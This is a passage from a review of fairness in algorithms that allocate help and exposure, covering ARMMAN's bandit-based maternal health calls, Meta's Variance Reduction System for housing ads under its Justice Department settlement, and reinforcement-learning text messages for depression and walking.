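In the first trial, the bandit's advantage over no calls was statistically significant (p = 0.044), but its advantage over enrolment order was less certain (p = 0.098). The two-stage method's result was much weaker in the second trial, which suggests that the size of the effect varies a lot between groups of mothers.

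The third study, *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025), tested whether calls changed what mothers did. It enrolled 34,453 mothers in three cohorts and randomly assigned half to a group in which decision-focused learning chose whom to call. The researchers also ran the algorithm on the other half to find out whom it would have called. Interviewers who did not know each mother's group then asked 23 health questions. The main comparison covers the first two cohorts and pairs mothers with nearly equal Whittle indices.

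| Answer | Without calls | With calls | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Still taking iron after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Baby weighed 2.5 kg or more at birth | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

The paper describes all three differences as significant, but the result for iron is not significant at the usual 5% level. It gives the relative increase for calcium as 28%, although the scores in its table imply about 25%. It treats the third question as a test of whether a mother knows her baby's weight, but the scoring counts only a weight of 2.5 kg or more as correct. On a separate question, 99% of mothers in both groups said they knew the weight. The difference on the third question therefore probably reflects the babies' weights, or how mothers reported them.

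With 23 questions, chance alone would produce about one significant difference on average. The group with calls also included only mothers who answered the health worker's call, about 77% of those the algorithm chose, while the comparison group had no such condition. Mothers who answer may already be more willing to follow advice, which might affect the comparison.

The third cohort showed no significant difference. Dasgupta and colleagues say this is because its mothers were already listening more, so they had probably heard the main advice without a call.

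### Who gets the calls

In the first week of the first trial, all of the bandit's calls went to mothers from four clusters, while calls made in order of enrolment reached 20 clusters. All the mothers the bandit called were unengaged, compared with 64% of those called in order of enrolment. By the seventh week, 31% of the mothers the bandit had called were engaged, compared with 14% of the unengaged mothers called in order of enrolment. So among mothers who had stopped listening, the bandit selected those most likely to start again.

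One defence of this is that a call that changes nothing helps nobody, but that assumes an extra week of listening is worth the same to every mother. In the example, if a week's advice were worth five times as much to B as to A, a call to B would be worth 1.11 and a call to A 1.0, so B should come first. The third cohort gives some evidence that the value varies, since more listening brought no detectable gain among mothers who already listened a lot.

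ARMMAN's staff raised the same concern in interviews for *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (Jain, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024), saying that the algorithm gave similar priority to mothers with very different risks of complications. ARMMAN gives a mother one risk point for education below a threshold, one for income below a threshold, and one for not owning her phone. It had found that the total score was closely related to later health. Many of the calls went to mothers with a score of 0 or 1, who have other resources and, in ARMMAN's view, gain little from a call.

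ARMMAN's own rules spread the calls to some extent. In the first trial, a mother could receive at most one call in a set number of weeks, and by the third study she could receive only one in total. The charity wanted to avoid repeatedly calling women whose listening did not change. The limit also stops the most responsive mothers from using up the calls, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a first call.

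Researchers have proposed several stronger remedies but tested them only in simulations or on past records. The field trials only compared bandits that maximized listening with calls in order of enrolment and with no calls.

### A guaranteed chance of a call

The simplest remedy is to guarantee every mother some calls. *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Li and Varakantham, 2022) requires the algorithm to choose every arm (here, a mother) at least once in each fixed period. With 225 calls a week and 7,668 mothers, the shortest possible period is 35 weeks. At that length, the guarantee takes up nearly all the calls, and the algorithm can decide little except their order.

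Herlihy, Prins and colleagues, in *Planning to Fairly Allocate*, instead keep each arm's probability of selection between a lower limit ℓ and an upper limit u in every round. The average probability, K/N, must lie between these limits. It was 225/7,668, or 2.9% a week, in ARMMAN's first trial. If ℓ were 1%, a mother who stayed for a year would have at least a 41% chance of receiving a call, and meeting that minimum would take about 77 of the 225 weekly calls.

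If these 77 calls went to mothers like B and the other 148 to mothers like A, they would add about 165 engaged weeks, compared with 225 if all the calls went to mothers like A. Fairness would therefore reduce the reward by 27%.

A guarantee applies to mothers whether or not they need a call, so some calls will go to women who would have listened anyway. *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (Sood, Jain and Gujar, 2024) proposes choosing people in proportion to how much they benefit, which avoids part of this problem. The paper measures benefit as the share of weeks a person would be in the good state if always chosen, minus the share if never chosen. This is 25 percentage points for A and 16 for B, so B would get 39% of the calls that the two share.

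### Sharing calls to balance results

Another approach looks at how well each group does instead of how many calls it gets. Killian, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, divide people into groups, split the weekly budget between the groups, and use the Whittle index to choose people within each one. They test two objectives for the split. Maximin makes the lowest group reward as high as possible, while maximum Nash welfare maximizes the product of the groups' rewards.

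One example has two calls to share between two groups. With b calls, the first group's reward is 2b + 1 and the second's is 4(b + 1).

| Objective | Calls to groups 1 and 2 | Rewards | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0 and 2 | 1 and 12 | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| Nash welfare | 1 and 1 | 3 and 8 | 11 | 24 | 3 |
| Maximin | 2 and 0 | 5 and 4 | 9 | 20 | 4 |

For maximin, the algorithm assigns calls one at a time, each to the group with the lowest average reward so far. For Nash welfare, it assigns each call to the group whose reward the call would raise by the largest proportion.

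The second rule favours small groups. Suppose one group has ten mothers and another has 90, and every mother is equally likely to respond. Each group's reward starts at one per mother, and each call adds one. With ten calls, the product of the two groups' rewards is highest when every call goes to the smaller group (20 × 90 = 1,800). Sharing the calls in proportion to group size gives 11 × 99 = 1,089. Killian and colleagues correct this by copying members of the smaller groups until all the groups are the same size, computing the split, and scaling it back to the true sizes.

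They tested the method on 200 simulated mothers in three groups that differed in how readily a call restored their engagement. The groups' results were two to four times more equal than under the ordinary Whittle policy by the Gini index, which is 0 when all groups do equally well. Total reward fell by at most 15%. The simulation allowed 60 calls a week for 200 mothers, about ten times ARMMAN's rate in the first trial. With so few calls in practice, helping one group leaves far fewer for the others, so the loss of reward might be different.

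Maximin performs badly when the worst-off group hardly responds to help. In another simulation, it used much of a larger budget on groups that calls could barely help, while the Nash rule shifted calls to groups that could benefit. If the poorest mothers are also the hardest to influence, maximin would keep calling them with little result.

A later simulation used American data on type 2 diabetes and six groups defined by age and sex. In *New Approach to Equitable Intervention Planning to Improve Engagement and Outcomes*, Killian, Jain and colleagues (2024) found that the fair policies reduced the gaps between groups by up to 85%. They also measured the extra staff effort that fairness required. To bring 200 of 300 patients to a healthy blood sugar level, the ordinary Whittle policy and the Nash policy each needed about 30 contacts a month, while maximin needed about 45. Simple rules that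 contacted only patients with high blood sugar needed up to 100.

Sood and colleagues point out that under these rules a group can do well on average while some of its members get no calls. The method also needs to know how each person responds.

In ARMMAN's programme, a model predicts how mothers will respond, and its errors may differ between groups. If it overestimates how much mothers in a poor district listen without help, a maximin planner will overrate how well they are doing and send them too few calls. *Group Fairness in Predict-Then-Optimize Settings for Restless Bandits* (Verma, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by combining decision-focused learning with an algorithm that divides the budget between groups, so that the fairness goal shapes both the model's training and the final choice.

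A simpler version changes the training objective without setting a budget for each group. *Towards Fairness Constrained Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, by Singh, Tambe and Taneja, adds a penalty that is zero when the selected mothers have the same mix of traits as the whole population and grows as the mixes diverge. They tested it on records from a maternal health programme. Matching the population prevents the algorithm from neglecting a group, but it gives no priority to mothers at higher risk.

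### Learning rewards from health workers

Instead of adding a fairness rule, ARMMAN could change the reward so that an engaged week counts for more when the mother is at high risk. Choosing the numbers by hand is difficult. Jain and colleagues gave every low-risk mother a reward of 0.3 whether or not she listened, so that calling her would bring no gain, and kept the rewards of 0 and 1 for high-risk mothers. In a simulation, the calls moved to the high-risk group, but the index still ranked the mothers who responded best first, and 388 of the 597 high-risk mothers had no chance of getting a call.

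Their alternative, WHIRL, learns the rewards from a health expert's instructions. It uses *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the rewards that would explain examples of good decisions. No expert could write out weekly choices for thousands of mothers, so the expert gives a general instruction instead, such as "move calls from risk scores 0 and 1 to 2 and 3".

The program takes the record of the last ten weeks and reassigns calls at random from mothers in the first category to mothers in the second. It then adjusts each mother's rewards until a Whittle policy would probably make the choices in the revised record. It simulates the coming weeks and shows the expert who would gain and who would lose calls. The expert can accept the result or give a new instruction.

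Jain and colleagues tested WHIRL on 2021 records of 2,127 mothers in Mumbai, with 71 calls a week. WHIRL left only seven high-risk mothers with no chance of a call. Calls and listening both rose among high-risk mothers and fell among low-risk ones. The table shows simulated results for other instructions.

| Instruction | Group expected to gain | Change in its calls | Change in its listening |
|---|---|---|---|
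| Move at most 30 calls a week from low to high risk | High-risk mothers | +18% | +0.3% |
| Favour non-Marathi speakers who missed the latest message | Non-Marathi speakers | +16% | +0.4% |
| Favour less educated mothers who do not own their phone | Less educated mothers | +25% | +0.4% |
| Same instruction | Mothers who do not own their phone | +54% | +1% |
| Favour mothers whose listening a call changes most | Those mothers | +260% | +11% |

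Listening changed little under the first three instructions, partly because only about 3% of the mothers got a call each week. Moving calls to mothers in greater need is worthwhile only if a small gain in their listening matters more than a larger gain in other mothers' listening. The simulation does not measure health, so it cannot show whether this is the case.

WHIRL also gives the expert a lot of power, since a mistaken instruction would take calls away from mothers who benefit from them. The simulated preview is the main safeguard against this. Jain and colleagues expect staff in different Indian states to give different instructions, and say the system needs testing with more staff before ARMMAN uses it.

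### Checking fairness without caste or religion

ARMMAN does not record caste or religion, so Wang and colleagues used education and income as markers when they tested the fairness of their system.

These markers can show whether poorer or less educated mothers get fewer calls, but they can hide differences between mothers with the same income. Suppose 500 of 1,000 low-income mothers belong to a disadvantaged caste, and the system calls 60 of the other 500 but none of the mothers from that caste. It then calls 6% of low-income mothers. If it also calls 6% of higher-income mothers, comparing call rates by income would show no gap. ARMMAN could look for gaps between castes by surveying volunteers who agree to state their caste, without adding caste to everyone's record.

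Kilkari, a government programme that ARMMAN runs, sends similar messages to about 3.2 million women at a time in 18 Indian states and territories. It has no demographic data. In *Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program*, Lalan, Verma and colleagues (2024) designed CHAHAK, a system for Kilkari that relies only on records of past calls.

The programme automatically removes a woman who listens to less than a quarter of the messages for six weeks. Many women share a family phone or work during the day, so the time of the call can determine whether they stay enrolled. CHAHAK uses a separate UCB algorithm for each woman to learn which of seven time slots suits her. In a simulation based on the records of 4,000 women in Odisha, CHAHAK reduced the average number of attempts needed to reach a woman from 4.9 to 2.5 a week.

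CHAHAK also selects who gets a visit from a community health worker or an automated reminder. It predicts how many weeks each woman will keep listening with and without this help, and ranks women by the ratio of the two. Extending a woman's listening from one week to three scores 3, while extending it from 10 weeks to 20 scores 2. Like Nash welfare, the ratio gives priority to proportional gains, so it favours women who are about to drop out, even though the system has no data on their circumstances. In the simulation, this ranking increased listening by 49.6 hours over eight weeks, compared with 31.5 hours when the same number of visits and reminders went to women at random.

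Lalan and colleagues suggest that the system could reduce inequality, because earlier research found that the most marginalised women benefit most from repeated call attempts. They could not test this because they had no demographic data. The programme could still count the women it never reaches, or those with no chance of a visit, much as Jain and colleagues counted high-risk mothers with no chance of a call. Lalan and colleagues planned to run a field study in one state next.

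## Housing advertisements on Meta's platforms

In 2022, Meta agreed with the US Justice Department to keep the racial and gender mix of the people who see a housing advertisement close to the mix of the people who could have seen it. To do this, it built the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which changes an advertisement's bids while it runs. Meta keeps no record of its users' race, so VRS estimates it from surnames and ZIP codes. In an outside test, VRS narrowed the gaps between the two mixes, but advertisements reached about a tenth fewer people for the same money.

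### How delivery skews an audience

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience and a budget. Each time a space opens on somebody's screen, Meta runs an auction among the advertisements aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality score}$$

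The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Meta's software usually also sets the bid, within the advertiser's budget.

Suppose an advertisement for a flat has a bid of $10 per click and a quality score worth $0.05. The software predicts a 2% chance that a certain woman will click and a 1% chance that a certain man will, so the advertisement's total value is $0.25 for her and $0.15 for him. If the best rival advertisement is worth $0.20 in both auctions, she sees the advertisement for the flat and he does not. Over a whole audience, a modest difference in predicted clicks can make most of the viewers women, even though the advertiser targeted both sexes equally.

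Outsiders cannot see these predictions, so researchers test the system by running pairs of advertisements at the same time, with the same audience and budget. Any difference in who sees them then comes from the platform's choices. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues introduced this method in 2019 and found audiences skewed by gender and race even when the targeting was neutral. According to Imana and colleagues, later audits found skews in job and education advertisements that may break anti-discrimination law.

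### From targeting to delivery

The legal case began in August 2018 with a complaint to the US housing department about the targeting options Meta offered and the way it delivered housing advertisements. In March 2019, Meta settled a separate lawsuit by civil rights groups and limited the targeting options. That settlement did not address delivery by machine learning (Claims Journal, 2022).

The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 and settled the same day. Under the department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta, which denied any wrongdoing, paid a penalty of $115,054 and promised to build a system that would reduce differences by sex and estimated race between the people eligible to see a housing advertisement and those who saw it. The agreement would last four years if the two sides agreed on numerical targets, which they did in January 2023.

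### The gap between two audiences

The *eligible audience* is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one advertisement of any kind on Meta's platforms in the last 30 days. Meta weights each person by the number of advertisements they saw in that period. If an audience has equal numbers of men and women, but women account for 60% of the advertisement views, the target mix is 60% women.

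The agreement compares this mix with the actual one by the *earth mover's distance*. If each mix were a set of piles of earth, one pile per group, the distance would be the smallest share of the earth that somebody would have to move to turn one set into the other. For separate groups it is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g \left|e_g - d_g\right|$$

where $e_g$ is group g's share of the eligible mix and $d_g$ is its share of the advertisement's *impressions*, the number of times it appeared on a screen. Meta calls this gap the variance, but it is unrelated to variance in statistics.

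| | White | Black | Hispanic | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible mix | 60% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Actual mix | 70% | 10% | 14% | 6% |
| Difference | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The differences add up to 20 points, and the gap is half that, or 10%. Moving 10% of all impressions from White users to the other groups would close it.

The gap measures parity and, unlike merit-proportional exposure, does not depend on how likely anyone is to click. In *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Meta's engineers Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) relate it to two conditions from lending. A gap of zero amounts to demographic parity if targeting only roughly describes whom the advertiser wants, and to equal opportunity if everyone who fits the targeting counts as qualified.

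The gap can stay small even when a small group loses a great deal. If Black users make up 8% of the eligible mix, an advertisement reaches none of them, and no other group's share falls, the gap is 8%, which is within a 10% limit.

### How VRS changes later bids

Once enough people have seen an advertisement, VRS adds up the impressions for each group and computes the gap, and it repeats the measurement as the campaign continues. Between measurements, a policy trained by reinforcement learning decides in each auction whether to raise the advertisement's bid or leave it unchanged. In another version, the policy chooses between raising and lowering the bid.

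Timmaraju and colleagues model the problem as a Markov decision process. The state consists of an *embedding* (a list of numbers that summarises the user) and a record of which groups have had too many impressions so far and which too few. The policy does not receive the user's sex or race, so it can shift the mix of people who see the ad only because the embedding carries some information about the user's group.

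The reward arrives at the end of a batch of impressions:

$$R = -\sum_i \left(n_i^{\text{after}} - n_i^{\text{before}}\right)\,\text{sign}(v_i)$$

Here $n_i$ counts the impressions to group i, and $v_i$ is the group's actual share minus its eligible share at the start of the batch. Suppose men have had too few impressions, and the next 100 go to 55 men and 45 women. The impressions to men add 55 to the reward and those to women subtract 45, so the reward is 10. Meta trains one policy for sex and another for race on past records, combines them by a fixed rule, and does not change the policies while they are in use.

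In the example of the flat, multiplying the bid for the man by 1.6 raises the total value to $0.21, enough to beat the rival. The advertiser now pays to reach somebody who is half as likely to click.

Because the gap is measured over the whole campaign, later impressions have to offset an early imbalance. If the eligible mix is half women and 70% of the first 300 impressions go to women, the gap closes at 1,000 impressions only if women get 290 of the remaining 700, or 41%. A woman who comes online late therefore has a lower chance of seeing the ad because other women saw it early.

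### Estimated race and added noise

Users report their own gender, and the calculation leaves out impressions to people whose gender is unknown. For race, Meta uses a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census statistics on surnames and places. Suppose 40% of Americans with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White, and Black Americans are three times as likely as White Americans to live in a certain ZIP code. Somebody with that surname in that ZIP code is then Black with probability

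$$\frac{0.4 \times 3}{0.4 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 1} = 67\%$$

Meta applies a threshold of 50% to these probabilities.

Errors in the estimates can hide a gap. Suppose there are only two groups, and the method misclassifies one in five people, both among viewers and among the eligible. The measured gap is 60% of the true one, so a true gap of 15% looks like 9% and passes a 10% limit. Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviews Meta's compliance, found in invented test data that the gap depended on the threshold. It accepted a 50% threshold because that figure is common in research and regulation.

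Meta also adds random noise to the counts so that nobody can work out an individual's race from them. This technique is called *differential privacy*. In the version that Timmaraju and colleagues describe, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

where smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 10 impressions. Meta counts impressions in batches and adds fresh noise to each, so the errors accumulate, but more slowly than the impressions do. With batches of 250, the error in a group's count is about 2% of the total after 1,000 impressions and about 0.2% after 100,000.

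Noise tends to widen the measured gap because it makes even a perfectly balanced advertisement look slightly unbalanced. Meta showed Guidehouse evidence that noise widened the gap on average. For advertisements with few impressions, noise can instead narrow the gap, because Meta replaces negative counts with zero.

### Coverage and the reviewer's reports

The targets apply to *coverage*, the share of housing advertisements whose gap is at most 10%, or at most 5%. Guidehouse checks coverage every four months. The table combines the March 2024 edition of Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* with the June and October editions.

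| Impressions | Gap | Target | Sept–Dec 2023 | Jan–Apr 2024 | May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 or more | Sex, up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| 300 or more | Sex, up to 5% | 78.3% | 83.8% | 84.2% | 86.3% |
| 300 or more | Race, up to 10% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
| 300 or more | Race, up to 5% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 59.5% | 64.0% |
| Over 1,000 | Sex, up to 10% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
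| Over 1,000 | Sex, up to 5% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| Over 1,000 | Race, up to 10% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| Over 1,000 | Race, up to 5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 64.3% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, and coverage for race rose in each period. However, the targets allow nearly one housing advertisement in five to have a racial gap above 10%, and about two in five to have one above 5%. An earlier round of targets was lower still, requiring 84.8% coverage for sex at the 10% limit when Guidehouse calculated that Meta had already reached 93.5%.

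Guidehouse's coverage figures matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse computed them from totals that Meta supplied for each advertisement, so the match confirms only the arithmetic, not the totals. Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent.

The reviews found two faults. In late 2023, about one sample in ten of the eligible audience contained less than three-quarters of the users Meta had requested. In the June edition, Guidehouse noted that Meta's calculation had omitted some housing advertisements that also carried another label, such as credit. Neither was large enough to push coverage below a target. In October, Guidehouse also checked whether noise could have raised coverage by moving advertisements across a limit. It judged this unlikely, because more advertisements had gaps just below each limit than just above it.

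### A test with 36 pairs of advertisements

Imana and colleagues tested VRS without Meta's data by running the same advertisement twice, once labelled as housing, which switches VRS on, and once without the label. Meta requires the label on real housing advertisements, so they used six advertisements for other things: a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They tested each for race and for gender on three separate audiences, which made 36 pairs. The audiences came from North Carolina voter records, with equal numbers of Black and White men and women. Each advertisement ran for a day on a budget of $20 and got about 1,500 impressions.

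In all 18 pairs used to measure the racial gap, the gap was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. With VRS, it was below 5% in 15 of those pairs. The gender gap was already below 5% without VRS in 15 of the other 18 pairs, so VRS had little to correct.

The baseline in this test favours VRS. Outsiders cannot see the eligible mix, so Imana and colleagues estimated it as the average mix of the advertisements that ran with VRS. VRS advertisements with similar mixes would therefore have small gaps even if those mixes were far from the true eligible mix. The test shows that VRS gave very different products similar audiences, but not how close those audiences were to Meta's actual target.

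On average, VRS also reduced the number of people each advertisement reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. When budgets are fixed, fairness therefore reduces reach, and advertisers and users share the loss. Meta does not report the bid changes or their cost to advertisers.

Imana and colleagues expected Meta's software to deliver the hair product advertisement disproportionately to Black women without VRS, so they counted each group separately for this advertisement. In four of six pairs, both groups saw the advertisement less often with VRS. This is *levelling down*, narrowing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without making the other better off. In a fifth pair, one group lost many viewers and the other did not gain as many.

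These were small campaigns for products other than housing, and the two advertisements in a pair faced different competition because they ran on separate audiences. Larger campaigns might lose more or less. Imana and colleagues also tried an alternative that splits an advertisement's budget, which reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost. Some of the loss therefore came from Meta's method rather than from parity itself.

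VRS changed the audience much less for job and credit advertisements, to which Meta had extended it voluntarily. The hair advertisement's audience was 43% to 44% Black when it was labelled as housing and 55% to 60% Black when it was labelled as a job or credit advertisement, compared with 60% to 65% without VRS. The gap stayed above 10% under both the job and credit labels. The test used only one advertisement on three audiences, but the result is consistent with the settlement, which set no targets outside housing.

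### What the settlement allows

Imana and colleagues argue that Meta could meet every target without giving more people access to housing advertisements. One reason is that the gap is measured in impressions rather than people. If the eligible audience is half women, an advertisement that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a gender gap of zero. Imana and colleagues recommend counting the people reached.

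Coverage also weights small and very large advertisements equally. Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political advertisements with 1.3 billion total impressions and found that the largest 19% received 79% of the impressions. If housing advertisements follow the same pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving 79% of impressions uncorrected.

They present this as a possibility and offer no evidence that Meta does it. Guidehouse's figures are slight evidence against it, since coverage was higher for advertisements with over 1,000 impressions than for the whole group with 300 or more. But the over-1,000 category is too broad to show how the very largest campaigns fared. Imana and colleagues suggest setting separate targets for each size of advertisement.

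The terms also have no rule against levelling down. Requiring that total impressions not fall would partly address this, though one person could still receive many of them.

Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, bases a similar critique on the same evaluation. She adds that VRS ignores combinations of traits, as well as protected traits other than race and gender, such as disability. Suppose the eligible mix has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and an advertisement goes only to Black men and White women. The race and gender gaps are both zero, although Black women and White men never see the advertisement.

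She also wants the goal to be independent of earlier delivery, whereas Meta weights each person by the advertisements they have already seen. Timmaraju and colleagues defend the baseline by arguing that an advertiser's targeting does not depend on the ranking algorithm and that Meta already restricts targeting for housing. That defence addresses who is eligible but not the weights, which make frequent users count for more in the goal.

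### Parity between groups and between similar people

Parity between groups does not guarantee that similar individuals are treated alike. Two users with nearly identical records may fall on opposite sides of a cut-off, so that one sees an advertisement every time and the other never does. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, study a rule against this. For an algorithm that chooses between two arms, they require

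$$|p(x) - p(x')| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

where p(x) is the probability of choosing the first arm for somebody with features x, and L sets how fast that probability may change. If there is one feature that runs from 0 to 1, and L is 2, the probability needs at least half of that range to climb from 0 to 1. People in between sometimes get the arm that is worse for them, which lowers the reward even when the algorithm knows everything.

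The rule also slows learning. When expected reward is linear in d features, the best possible regret without the rule is of order √T. Under the rule, and measured against the best policy that obeys it, Xue and colleagues prove that regret has the order

$$\sqrt{T} + T^{(d-2)/(d-1)}$$

for d of at least 4, apart from logarithmic factors. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, √T is 100. The second term is about 460 with four features and 3,600 with ten. It arises because the best way to raise the probability depends on how many people lie near each part of the boundary between the two arms, and the algorithm has to learn that all along the boundary.

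This rate does not apply to the parity that VRS is designed to achieve. If the groups and their target shares are known, the best policy under parity fills each group's share with its most promising members. This policy needs only one cut-off per group, which is much easier to learn than the shape of a whole boundary. That suggests the algorithm would lose less reward while learning, although it would still lose reward to parity itself. The similarity rule does not ensure parity, because if the groups differ in their recorded features, an algorithm can treat similar people alike and still show most of its housing advertisements to one group.

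### After June 2026

In their *Letter to the Hon. John G. Koeltl* (2023), the two sides told the judge that the agreement would end on 27 June 2026. As of November 2025, the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* listed no filing after January 2023, and so no extension. Unless the parties extended the agreement later, Meta's duty to meet the targets and pay for outside reviews has expired, and so has the Justice Department's promise not to sue over the same allegations. However, the department permanently gave up the claims it had when the agreement took effect. The federal law against housing discrimination still applies.

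It is unclear whether VRS still runs. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023), Meta's vice president for civil rights, announced that VRS had covered American housing advertisements since January 2023 and job and credit advertisements since October, and would expand to Canada. He gave no end date, and Meta last updated the announcement in December 2023. The settlement never required VRS for job and credit advertisements, so Meta could have switched it off for those at any time.

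## Text messages for depression and anxiety

Meta had to report how closely the audience for housing advertisements matched a target. Researchers have published no such comparison for three deployments of algorithms that choose text messages for people with symptoms of depression or anxiety, so nobody outside the projects can tell whether subgroups received different messages.

These algorithms tried to maximize mood ratings, step counts or ratings of how helpful a message was. Like listening to ARMMAN's calls, these rewards are proxies, in this case for recovery. Measuring them also requires the user to answer messages or carry a phone with an app running, and a depressed person may stop doing either.

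### StayWell

StayWell is a 60-day texting programme developed at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025) tested it by randomly assigning 1,121 American adults to three groups. In the adaptive group, an algorithm decided each day whether to send a tip, which of six kinds to send and when. The tips came from two established talking therapies and covered skills such as tolerating distress. In the random group, the system made these choices by chance. The control group received no tips. All three groups got a daily text asking them to rate their mood from 1 to 9.

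That rating was the algorithm's reward. The algorithm fitted a separate regression model for each person and updated it every morning, using the day of the week, the person's average mood over the past week and the messages already sent. It did not use age, race, language or symptom scores. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues do not describe a rule for exploration.

| | Adaptive | Random | Mood question only |
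|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in depression score (scale of 0 to 24) | 3.14 | 2.50 | 2.66 |
| Fall in anxiety score (scale of 0 to 21) | 2.94 | 2.10 | 2.18 |
| Mood questions answered | 74% | 76% | 81% |

Across the three groups, depression scores fell by 25% and anxiety scores by 24%. The adaptive group improved most, but chance could explain its advantage (p = 0.23 for depression and 0.053 for anxiety). Arévalo Avalos and colleagues suggest that answering a daily question about mood may itself help people. But people tend to sign up when they feel worst and then improve anyway, and without an untreated group there is no way to tell how much of the fall was due to that.

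The algorithm seems to have personalized very little. Random choice would send each person each kind of tip about eight times in 60 days. In the adaptive group, the averages for the six kinds ranged from 8.0 to 8.4. Nobody in that group received any kind more than 18 times, which was also the maximum in the random group. An algorithm that had found the best kind of tip for somebody would have sent it far more often. The trial's algorithm may still have adjusted the timing or order of the tips. Six kinds of tip at three times of day, plus no tip, make 19 choices, so a model that learns from one person alone can try each only about three times. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues suggest pooling data from all users or running the programme for longer.

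The only subgroups they compared were people with milder and more severe symptoms at the start. Among the 403 people with depression scores below 10, the adaptive group's scores fell by 1.18 points more than the random group's (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 2.26). Their discussion claims an advantage over both other groups, but the reported test shows one only over the random group. Among the 546 people with higher scores, the three groups did not differ significantly. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the main results and made four such comparisons, so the finding may be due to chance. If it is real, the algorithm helped people with milder symptoms, who had less need of help.

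The trial balanced English and Spanish speakers between the groups and recorded race, gender, education and difficulty paying for basic needs, but the article gives no results for any of these. An earlier version of StayWell had helped Latino users more than non-Latino white users. Only 69 people in this trial were Latino, too few to show whether the algorithm changed that difference.

### Walking messages for people with diabetes and depression

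DIAMANTE, a 24-week programme, sent messages to encourage people with diabetes and depressive symptoms to walk more. The trial's protocol, *mHealth app using machine learning to increase physical activity*, set a target of 276 low-income patients from ethnic minorities, to be recruited at primary care clinics. When the pandemic interrupted clinic recruitment, the researchers also advertised online. In *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024) analysed 168 people, 63 recruited from San Francisco's public clinics and 105 recruited online.

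The control group received one message a week asking about mood. The random and adaptive groups also received daily messages about their steps and about reasons or ways to walk. In the adaptive group, a Thompson sampling algorithm began with random messages, then chose among five options for feedback, four for motivation and four times of day. The reward was the number of steps the person took over the coming day, and the context included earlier steps and messages, age, gender and depression score at the start.

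| Estimated steps a day | Adaptive | Random | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the trial | 3,197 | 3,698 | 3,480 |
| Gain over 24 weeks | 606 | 59 | 136 |
| End of the trial | 3,803 | 3,757 | 3,616 |

The adaptive group's steps rose by 19%, significantly faster than in the other two groups. But it started lowest and ended only about 50 steps a day ahead of the random group. The starting differences were not statistically significant, and a group that starts low by chance tends to rise whatever messages it receives. The statistical model allowed people to differ in their starting level but not in their trend, which can make a difference in trends look more certain than it is.

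The planned subgroup analysis compared clinic patients with people recruited online. In the adaptive group, steps rose by 31% among clinic patients and 12% among online recruits. The adaptive group improved significantly faster than the other two groups only among clinic patients. Most clinic patients had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, and they were more likely than online recruits to speak Spanish and to have less education. This is encouraging evidence that such an algorithm can benefit people whom digital health research often leaves out, but each group had only about 20 clinic patients.

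Aguilera and colleagues do not report the effect by language, although 40 of the participants preferred Spanish and the trial balanced the groups by language. The larger effect among clinic patients could reflect language, income or the care they were receiving. *The Impact of an Adaptive mHealth Intervention* (Leng, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2025) gives results by language, but for patients' ratings of how well their clinicians communicated. Ratings fell slightly among both English and Spanish speakers, but neither change was significant. These figures combine all three trial groups, so they cannot show whether the algorithm worked equally well in both languages.

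The algorithm sent no motivational message on 9% of days, compared with 24% in the random group. It favoured messages about the health benefits of walking, which made up 37% of its choices, compared with 25%. It used age, gender and depression score, so it could have chosen differently for older men and younger women, for example, but Aguilera and colleagues report only the totals. The only outcome they report is steps, so the article does not show whether walking more relieved anyone's depression.

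### Ratings from one user in five

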